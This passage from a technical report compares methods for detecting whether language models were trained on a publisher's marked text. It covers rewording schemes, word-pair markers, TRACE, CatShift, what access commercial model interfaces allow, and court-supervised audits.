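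More documents make this worse, as more queries did for SIGIL. Suppose the shift caused by the keys has a standard deviation across draws of 1.3 times the standard error calculated by the t-test. The total spread is then √(1 + 1.3²) = 1.64 times the calculated standard error, which gives a false-positive rate of about 16% under a normal distribution. With four times as many documents, the standard error halves and the rate rises to about 28%, approaching 50% as the collection grows further.

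The STAMP paper also recommends clipping the most extreme 5% of the differences before the t-test. Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang found that clipping lowered the average difference below zero for models not trained on the documents in every case they tried, which raised the false-positive rate further. The 15.8% figure is without clipping.

A plausible reason is that an awkward published version affects dᵢ in full, while an awkward private version is averaged with the other private versions. Suppose there are eight private versions, and one version in 100 reads badly and has a perplexity 80 points higher than normal. About 1% of documents will have a difference of +80 and about 8% a difference of −10, so the average is zero. If clipping reduces the +80 to +10 and leaves the −10 unchanged, the average falls to −0.7. The bias should then be larger with more private versions, and Huang, Chaudhuri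 and Wang found a larger shift with eight than with four.

#### What one draw of the keys can prove

The STAMP paper describes a "designated public key" for the published version and notes that each document can have its own set of keys. In the benchmark experiments, however, Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi picked one version at random to publish for the whole benchmark. They also used a single public key for the abstracts and the newsletter.

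One random choice among m + 1 versions does support a valid test. The tester calculates the average perplexity of each complete version of the collection and ranks the published one among them. With m private versions as controls, the p-value can't be lower than 1/(1 + m). With five private versions, beyond which Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi saw little further gain, the lowest possible p-value is 1/6, or about 0.17. To reach 0.05, the owner needs

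1/(1 + m) ≤ 0.05, so m ≥ 19

and to reach 0.01, m has to be at least 99. For the news site, 19 private versions would mean 5,700 unpublished rewordings. A p-value of 3 × 10⁻¹² from a handful of versions therefore can't come from the draw of the keys. It depends on the t-test's assumption about the documents.

The owner can make STAMP's test valid and keep its sensitivity by randomly drawing the published version of each document separately. The editor would prepare, say, five versions of every article, and a program would pick one at random to publish, independently for each article. To calculate the p-value, the tester would simulate those 300 picks 999 times, compute d̄ for each set, and rank the real d̄ among the simulated values. With two versions per article, this is the paired design from the section on random draws.

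As with traps, any corrections have to come before the draw. Quotation also remains a problem, because people who quote an article repeat its published wording. The STAMP paper argues that publication would affect the private versions as much as the public one, since they mean the same thing. That may hold for people who discuss the article without quoting it.

### SPECTRA and its reference model

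In *Perturb Your Data*, Shetty, Haque and colleagues (2025) propose SPECTRA, in which a language model writes several ordinary paraphrases of each document. A separate scoring model then scores each paraphrase with Min-K%++, a variant of Min-K% that adjusts each token's log-probability for how spread out the model's predictions are at that point. The owner publishes a paraphrase whose score is close to the original's. The method requires neither private versions nor special control over how a model generates text.

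The owner tests a suspect model by dividing the published version's score by the original's, once under the suspect model and once under the scoring model. A paired t-test then checks whether the suspect model's ratios are lower on average than the scoring model's. Min-K%++ scores are negative and training moves them towards zero, so a lower ratio suggests that the suspect model was trained on the published version.

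Shetty and colleagues continued pretraining existing models on 5 billion tokens, with each marked collection making up less than 0.001% of those tokens. They report that p-values were at least nine orders of magnitude lower for collections in the training data than for collections outside it. This gap shows that the method responds to training, but it does not measure the false-positive rate.

SPECTRA takes its null from a reference model (the scoring model) rather than from a random key. The test assumes that a suspect model that was not trained on the articles would give the same average ratio as the scoring model, which is not guaranteed. The owner selects paraphrases that match the originals under the scoring model. Under a different model the match will be looser, and if that model assigns higher probability to machine-written text than to human writing, as many do, its ratios will be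 lower even if it was never trained on the articles.

The method already provides part of the remedy because the program picks each paraphrase at random, with higher probabilities for closer matches. An owner who saved all the candidates could rerun the picks to create controls and rank the published set among them.

### Word pairs

Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang designed their own marker so that the p-value would follow from the draw of the key alone. The key is a secret list of word pairs, and the edits to the text make the two words of each pair appear together more often than they otherwise would.

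The candidate words ranked between about 50th and 500th by the number of questions containing them. A program drew 250 secret pairs at random from the roughly 100,000 that these 450 or so words can form. For each question that contained exactly one word of a secret pair, GPT-5 judged whether it could add the missing word, or remove the one already there, without changing the meaning. It then rewrote only the affected parts. In the first of three rounds, it added about one word per question and removed about two. Later rounds changed less.

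In one example, the marked version of "Which best describes what keeps the Moon orbiting around Earth?" is "Which is found by scientists to best describe what keeps the Moon circling Earth?" The additions are "found" and "scientists", which can appear anywhere in the same question as their partners.

To test a model, Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang asked it to write 20,000 questions. For every possible pair, secret or not, they calculated the correlation between the two words' appearances in these questions and subtracted the correlation in the original, unmarked dataset. They counted a pair as raised if the difference was at least 0.03.

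#### The hypergeometric p-value

Let N be the number of possible pairs, K the number of raised pairs, d the number of secret pairs, and X the number of secret pairs that are raised. If the model's outputs have no connection with the key, the secret pairs are a random sample of d from the N. X then follows the hypergeometric distribution, which is the distribution of the number of red balls in d draws without replacement from an urn of N balls, K of them red. The p-value is the probability of drawing X or more red balls.

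Suppose 5,000 of the 100,000 pairs are raised. A random sample of 250 would contain 12.5 of them on average. If 25 of the secret pairs are raised, the p-value is just under 0.001.

This test relies on the same randomisation argument, so it makes no assumption about the outputs. They can be repetitive, the pairs can overlap, and the model can have any habits, because these affect K but not the chance that a random key hits the raised pairs. The test therefore doesn't need the green-list count's rules against repetition or the independent documents that STAMP's t-test requires. When Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang tested 1,000 random keys on two unmarked models, the false-positive rate stayed close to the nominal rate and generally below it.

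#### TRACE

TRACE is the closest alternative that also works with generated text alone. *Leave No TRACE* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces it for detecting fine-tuning. TRACE rewords a dataset using a language model with SynthID-Text, a watermark from Google DeepMind. SynthID draws several candidate tokens from the model's own probabilities and runs a knockout tournament between them, instead of favouring a green list. The secret key and the preceding tokens determine a row of random 0s and 1s for each candidate, and candidates with more 1s tend to win. Each token keeps its original probability when averaged over all keys.

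A model fine-tuned on such text tends to write tokens with more 1s than expected by chance. TRACE scores only the positions where an auxiliary model is most uncertain about the next token, because the key had the most influence there. Under the null, the random key gives a model not trained on the text an expected score of 1/2. However, the p-value comes from a z-test that treats the scored tokens as independent, so repeated contexts and copying from the prompt can make it unreliable here too.

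The TRACE paper reports p-values from 2 × 10⁻¹⁷², for a small Llama model fine-tuned on medical questions, to 0.05, for another model fine-tuned on the same data. Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang note that the share of tokens TRACE scores varies between experiments and that the best share differs from case to case, so an accuser has to choose the share without using the key.

#### Results and dilution

Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang fine-tuned four models on 1,000 marked questions from each of three benchmarks separately, using five different keys for each pairing of model and benchmark. At a threshold of 5%, they detected their own marker in 58 of the 60 runs. TRACE gave a detection in 36 runs and generation-mode radioactivity in 10. Chance alone would produce about three detections.

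The comparison is somewhat unfair to the green lists, because Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang used a weak setting (δ = 1), while Sander and colleagues used δ = 4 in their pretraining experiments. With grey-box access, green lists beat word pairs on one of the models, Llama-3 8B, even at the weak setting. Their median p-values in reading mode were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, compared with 10⁻⁵ to 0.002 for word pairs.

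They also diluted the marked ARC-Challenge questions with unmarked abstracts of research papers. The table gives the median p-value over five keys.

| Marked share of the fine-tuning text | Llama-3.2 3B | Llama-3 8B | Gemma-2 2B | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.00004 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 3.3% | 0.04 | 0.0005 | 0.009 | 0.0004 |
| 1.6% | 0.26 | 0.0009 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.7% | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.05 |

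At 0.7%, the signal was no longer significant in the two smaller models and was only just significant in Gemma-2 9B. All of these experiments used fine-tuning, with three passes through the data, and Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang leave pretraining to future work. The news site's 180,000 tokens would be about one part in 80 million of a 15-trillion-token pretraining set. A model pretrained on that set would also be unlikely to imitate the site when asked to write something, whereas the fine-tuned models had just been trained to write test questions. Word pairs have the soundest p-value of the methods in this section, but there is no evidence yet that they would detect pretraining on a website.

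### What rewording does to the text

Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang compared how well three kinds of marker preserve test questions. They used another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to judge whether each marked question had the same meaning as the original and whether the two were equally fluent.

| Measure | Word pairs | SynthID rewording (TRACE) | Green-list rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning, MMLU | 96% | 84% | 82% |
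| Same meaning, ARC-Challenge | 93% | 88% | 90% |
| Equally fluent, MMLU | 93% | 88% | 86% |
| Equally fluent, ARC-Challenge | 88% | 93% | 95% |
| Average change in models' accuracy, MMLU | 0.6 points | 1.3 points | 1.5 points |
| Average change in models' accuracy, ARC-Challenge | 0.4 points | 2.2 points | 2.4 points |

Local edits preserve meaning best, but forcing particular words into short questions can make them clumsy. Part of the advantage also comes from using a larger editing model. GPT-5 made the word-pair edits, while the much smaller Llama-3.1 8B did the rewording for the other two methods, which need control over how the model picks each token. GPT-5's interface doesn't offer that control. Sander and colleagues show a physics question that lost its meaning when an 8-billion-parameter model reworded it but kept it when a 70-billion-parameter model did.

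A reworded benchmark mainly needs to still rank models correctly. In the STAMP experiments, rewording with the 70-billion-parameter model changed the scores of five models by about three points at most and kept their order the same on all four benchmarks. Lookalike characters, by contrast, lowered one model's score on TriviaQA by 29 points. Sander and colleagues found that rewording kept the ranking on ARC-Easy the same even when 80% of the tokens were green. On their MMLU sample, one small model's accuracy rose from 38% to 42%, but it also rose when the questions were reworded without the watermark, so the rewording itself was responsible.

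Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi asked 40 researchers to review reworded versions of abstracts they had written. Four preferred the new version, 24 found it acceptable, 11 wanted minor changes and one wanted major changes. When GPT-4 rated reworded abstracts on the same scale, it rated 83% as better than the originals and only 1% as needing changes. The human sample is small, but the difference suggests that ratings by language models, including those in the table above, may overstate how acceptable machine rewording is to writers.

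If the news site's journalists reacted as those researchers did, about 90 of the 300 articles would need changes. Quotations should not go through the program at all, because they must stay word for word. Other text also needs care, since a phrase like "found by scientists" is harmless in a test question but is a factual claim in a news report. The editor would have to restrict rewording to the site's own narration and have a journalist check every version before the draw.

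## What access to the model each test needs

An editor's choice of marker determines what access they will later need from the developer. A random string is easy to add to a page, but testing for it requires token probabilities. Testing for word pairs requires only the model's output text, although they take far more editing.

| Method | What the tester reads from the model | What the owner does before publication | What the owner keeps | Does the p-value come from a random draw? |
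|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings | Loss on the string | Adds one random string to every document | The secret seed | Yes |
| Lookalike characters | Loss on part of the marked text | Replaces a random set of letters | The secret seed and the unmarked text | Yes |
| Traps written by language models | Loss on the trap | Inserts generated text many times | The generator, its settings and any selection rule | Yes, if the owner can repeat the procedure |
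| Invented facts | Loss on a statement of the facts, or written answers to questions | Publishes many descriptions of an invented thing | The complete lists of possible details | Yes, if the tester ranks the possible combinations |
| STAMP | Perplexity of every version | Publishes one of several rewordings | The private rewordings | Not in the original form; yes with a separate draw for each document |
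| Green lists, reading mode | The most likely next token at each position, and the tokenizer | Rewords the text with a secret key | The key | Partly; it also assumes independent predictions |
| Green lists, generation mode | Written text | Rewords the text with a secret key | The key | Partly; it also assumes independent tokens |
| TRACE | Written text | Rewords the text with a secret key | The key | Partly; it also relies on a normal approximation |
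| Word pairs | Written text | Edits the text so that secret pairs of words occur together | The secret pairs, the candidate words and the original text | Yes |
| Dataset inference | Loss and other scores based on probabilities | Nothing | Unpublished texts of exactly the same kind | No |

### What one random string reveals at each level of access

Suppose the editor's string has 20 characters, each drawn from a set of 100, and the model treats each character as one token. A model that never trained on the string gives each character a probability of about 1/100, so its loss is about 4.6. If training on the string raises the typical probability to 1/20, the loss falls to 3.0.

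With full token probabilities for submitted text, the tester can calculate that loss and compare it with the losses on 999 controls. If the losses on single tokens have a standard deviation of 1.5, the controls' average losses over 20 tokens have a standard deviation of 1.5/√20, or about 0.34. The published string's loss is then almost five standard deviations below the controls' mean and will almost certainly rank first, for a p-value of 0.001.

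The same model will never write the string. Training has made the string about 10¹⁴ times as likely as before, but the probability of producing all 20 characters is still only (1/20)²⁰, or about 10⁻²⁶. Even if the tester supplies the first ten characters, the chance that the model adds the other ten is about 1 in 10¹³. Always choosing the most likely token doesn't help either, because the output differs from the string as soon as another character has a higher probability.

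Some interfaces return a short list of the most likely next tokens. A tester who can submit the string one character at a time can count how often the list includes the correct next character. A randomly drawn character is on a list of five at most 5% of the time, so a string that was not in the training data should match at about one position in 20. The chance of eight or more matches is about 3 in a million. The signal is much weaker if the interface reveals only the most likely token. The correct character might then come first at only two positions, and the chance of at least two matches in an unseen string is 1.7%.

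If the model returns only text, the tester has to estimate probabilities by counting. They could submit the beginning of the string 200 times and record which character the model writes next. The correct character would appear about ten times and a typical wrong one about twice. The tester could then rank the correct character among the 100 possible ones, breaking ties at random, and repeat the whole procedure for the other 19 positions. If the model never trained on the string, every rank is equally likely at each position, so the tester can combine the 20 ranks into a valid p-value. This would take 4,000 queries to get information that a grey-box tester gets in one pass.

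This counting method is only a sketch, and it requires a model that continues the tester's text from exactly where it stops. A chat model instead treats the text as a message and writes a reply. *Deprecation notice*, a list compiled by a user of OpenAI's developer forum, gives 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for the company's older text-continuation models, such as davinci-002.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic return

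Anyone can run a model with published weights on their own hardware and read every probability. With a closed model, the tester can read only what the developer's interface returns. The table shows what OpenAI and Anthropic documented in late November 2026.

| Models | Probabilities for text the model writes | Probabilities for text the tester submits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | No | No |
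| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | No | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Yes, with reasoning switched off | No |
| Claude models, through the OpenAI-compatible interface | No | No |

For the newest models, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* tells developers to remove every setting that requests probabilities. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* allows these settings only when the model's reasoning effort is "none", an option that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol lack. Where probabilities are available, they cover only the text the model generates. The format described in OpenAI's *Create a model response* has a probability field for output text but not for submitted text.

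Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes an interface that lets software written for OpenAI's models work with Claude. The interface ignores requests for probabilities and always leaves that field empty in the response. Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang, citing Anthropic's main documentation, write that closed models such as Claude provide neither a tokenizer nor next-token predictions.

An editor could not get around these limits by asking GPT-6 Luna to repeat the string and reading the probabilities of its answer. Any competent model can copy a string from the request, so high probabilities would not be evidence that the model was trained on it. The editor could instead submit half of the string, ask for the rest and look at the list of likely tokens for the first character of the answer. However, a chat model may begin with an introductory phrase, and once it writes a wrong character,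 its later predictions no longer follow the published string.

On these interfaces, the editor therefore can't run the standard tests for random strings, lookalike characters or traps, or use STAMP, dataset inference or the loss test for invented facts. Reading mode is also impractical because, although it needs only the most likely token at each position, chat models don't supply that for text they didn't generate. The editor can still use questions about invented facts, generation mode, TRACE and word pairs, but none of these has been shown to detect 300 articles in the pretraining data of a large commercial model.

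Access can also disappear during an investigation. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user of OpenAI's forum reported that requests for probabilities from GPT-5.2 had stopped working a few days earlier. An editor who can get probabilities from a suspect model should run the planned test soon and save the raw responses.

### What text-only tests cost in queries

A grey-box test of a random string needs 1,000 short passes through the model, one for the published string and one for each control, without generating any text. Text-only tests need many generated answers, because each answer gives little information about the probabilities behind it.

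Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang collected 20,000 generated questions for each word-pair test. When they varied the number on one model, Llama-3 8B, 5,000 questions were enough for a p-value below 0.01 on all three benchmarks. The test needs this many because it relies on estimated correlations between words. With n questions, each estimate has a sampling error of roughly 1/√n, so halving the error from 0.014 to 0.007 means going from 5,000 questions to 20,000. At 5,000, the error is about half the 0.03 increase the test is designed to detect.

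TRACE needs fewer answers because it scores individual tokens. Zhang, Chen and colleagues generated 100,000 tokens per test, the equivalent of fewer than 1,000 complete answers, and scored 40,000 of those tokens. Testing for an invented fact takes even less querying. Cui and colleagues asked about each of four attributes 100 times, for a total of 400 short questions. But the editor has more work to do before publication, because the model has to learn the fact well enough to state it.

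All these figures come from models that had recently been trained on the marked text. Measuring a weaker trace would take more queries. If the correlations rose by half as much, the tester would need about four times as many outputs to measure the rise with the same relative precision.

Some tests also depend on which settings an interface accepts. Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran TRACE with the suspect model at a temperature of 0.5, which makes its output less random than usual. GPT-6.2 does not accept a temperature setting, and Claude models from version 4.7 onwards reject any value below 1. A tester could still run TRACE at the default setting, but its power might differ from the published results. The word-pair experiments used a temperature of 1, so this restriction does not affect them. However, Anthropic's compatible interface returns one answer per request, so 20,000 outputs would take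 20,000 requests.

Text-only tests also need a prompt that leads the model to write text similar to the marked collection. Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang tried four prompts on Llama-3 8B and got p-values between 4 × 10⁻⁶ and 9 × 10⁻⁴, so the wording mattered little. A request for a local news report would probably work less well on a commercial model, which could draw on reports from thousands of other sites.

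### Changes between pretraining and the finished product

Chat training, filters on the model's answers, and the system prompt (hidden instructions that the developer places before each conversation) can all weaken the trace of a marker. Cui and colleagues mention earlier research in which later training damaged models' memory of random strings more than of facts written in ordinary language. An editor's random string could therefore be harder to detect in a chat model than in the pretrained model it came from.

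These changes do not invalidate a random-draw p-value. The proof in the second section applies to any finished system, including its system prompt and filters, as long as nothing in that system depends on which marker the editor drew. A watermark that the developer adds to the model's output does not invalidate the p-value either. Anthropic's documentation indicates that Claude's text carries one by default, but the watermark's key is unrelated to the editor's, so it can favour the editor's secret word pairs only by chance.

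A model update between scorings can make the comparison of losses unfair. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that on 24 June 2026 the company changed the model behind the name "chat-latest". If the editor had scored the published string the day before and the controls the day after, the two sets of losses would have come from different models. The editor can prevent this by requesting a dated version of the model where one exists, and by submitting the published string and the controls in random order. The word-pair test is less sensitive to updates. Its 20,000 outputs can come from before and after an update, because a model that never trained on the articles contains no information about the secret pairs in either version.

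Web search, by contrast, can invalidate the test. If the editor asks a chatbot where Heritage Pie comes from and the chatbot looks it up on the editor's site, its answer will be Argentina even if it never trained on the page. The answer then depends on the marker even though the null hypothesis is true. OpenAI's interface for developers offers web search as an optional tool, so a tester should use that interface with the tool switched off, rather than a chatbot that may search by itself.

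### CatShift

A tester who can't obtain probabilities may still be able to train the model further. Many developers have sold fine-tuning as a service, in which the customer uploads examples and receives an adjusted model without seeing its weights. Xiong, Wang and colleagues use this service in CatShift, which they introduced in June 2025 in *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models*. The articles need no marker. The test has four steps:

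1. The tester divides the articles into two groups and fine-tunes the model on the first, training it to write the second half of each article from the first half.
2. The original and fine-tuned models both complete the articles in the second group. The tester measures how similar the two completions of each article are.
3. The tester makes the same measurements for a reference set of texts that the model has certainly not trained on.
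4. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two whole distributions, checks whether the similarity scores for the articles differ from those for the reference set.

Xiong and colleagues expect fine-tuning to change the completions more if the model has already trained on the articles, because fine-tuning then reactivates stored patterns. They tested their method, CatShift, on 22 subsets of the Pile. For Pythia-410M, its p-values separated training text from held-out text with an AUC of 0.979, and it detected 21 of the 22 training sets at a false-positive rate of 5%.

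An editor could not count on that result, because detecting 21 of the 22 training sets required a looser threshold than Xiong and colleagues suggest. They could choose it because they knew which texts the model had trained on. At their suggested threshold, a p-value below 0.1, CatShift detected 15 of the 22, with no false positives. For two of the other models, it produced one false positive each at that threshold.

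CatShift was also tested on GPT-3.5, a commercial model, for about $156 per dataset. The p-value was 6 × 10⁻⁵ for books believed to be in the model's training data and 0.71 for books outside it. The method can therefore run through a commercial service, but two results are too few to estimate its error rates reliably. The two groups of books also differ in age, the same problem that affected WikiMIA.

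The p-value does not come from a random draw. Like dataset inference, CatShift needs a reference set of the same kind as the articles, because any difference in subject or style can change how the model responds to fine-tuning. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test also detects differences in either direction, so a collection whose completions changed unusually little could get a low p-value. The editor could make the reference set fairer by randomly choosing some articles to withhold from publication, but few news sites would want to. Even then, other people could quote only the published articles.

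A developer who wanted to hide its training data could interfere with the test. In one experiment, Xiong and colleagues added random noise to the scores from which a fine-tuned model chooses its next token. The p-value rose from below 0.001 to 0.088, so CatShift would still have detected training at a threshold of 0.1, but not at 0.05. The model's perplexity rose only from 22.9 to 24.9.

OpenAI is also phasing out its self-serve fine-tuning service. A forum post, *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, quotes a company notice that existing active customers can start new fine-tuning jobs only until 6 January 2027. After that, a tester would need OpenAI's cooperation to run CatShift on its models.

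### Access through a court or an auditor

A court could order a developer to let an expert test the model, or the two sides could agree on an independent auditor. For a random string, the auditor could need only to run the published string and 999 controls through the model and report the 1,000 losses. At 40 characters per string, that is at most about 40,000 tokens, and the model would not have to generate any text. The editor would not need to see the weights, and the developer would not need to know in advance which string was published.

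The developer should not run this test alone. It could search the web or its own training data for the 1,000 strings, find the one the editor published, and alter the result. To prevent this, the developer could give the auditor a cryptographic hash of the model's weights before receiving the strings. The auditor would then obtain a copy with the same hash, check that it behaves like the commercial model in dispute, and run the test on it.

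Supervised access would also let the auditor test the model from the end of pretraining, before chat training had weakened the trace. If the developer had saved earlier copies, the auditor could test those too. The auditor and developer would have to agree beforehand on which copies to test and correct for the number of tests.

An auditor could learn much more from access to the training data than from access to the model. The auditor could search for the string, count its copies and read the web addresses recorded with them. Those addresses could show whether the developer copied the editor's site or an aggregator, which no test of the model can do. The search would also work for unmarked articles. It would have to cover the data used for training after cleaning, since a raw download may contain pages that never reached the model. If the articles were there but the string was missing, the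 developer would probably have filtered it out.

The court orders described in the first section went only to parties that had already sued, so the editor may need one marker to justify asking for access and another to use once a court has granted it. The first could be an invented fact that the editor can ask about through the public interface, and the second a random string for a supervised test, each with its own sealed seed. To keep the overall false-positive rate at 1%, the editor could test each marker at 0.5%. If the invented fact never produces a detection, the string would be useful only if the editor had other grounds for asking the court to let an expert examine the model.
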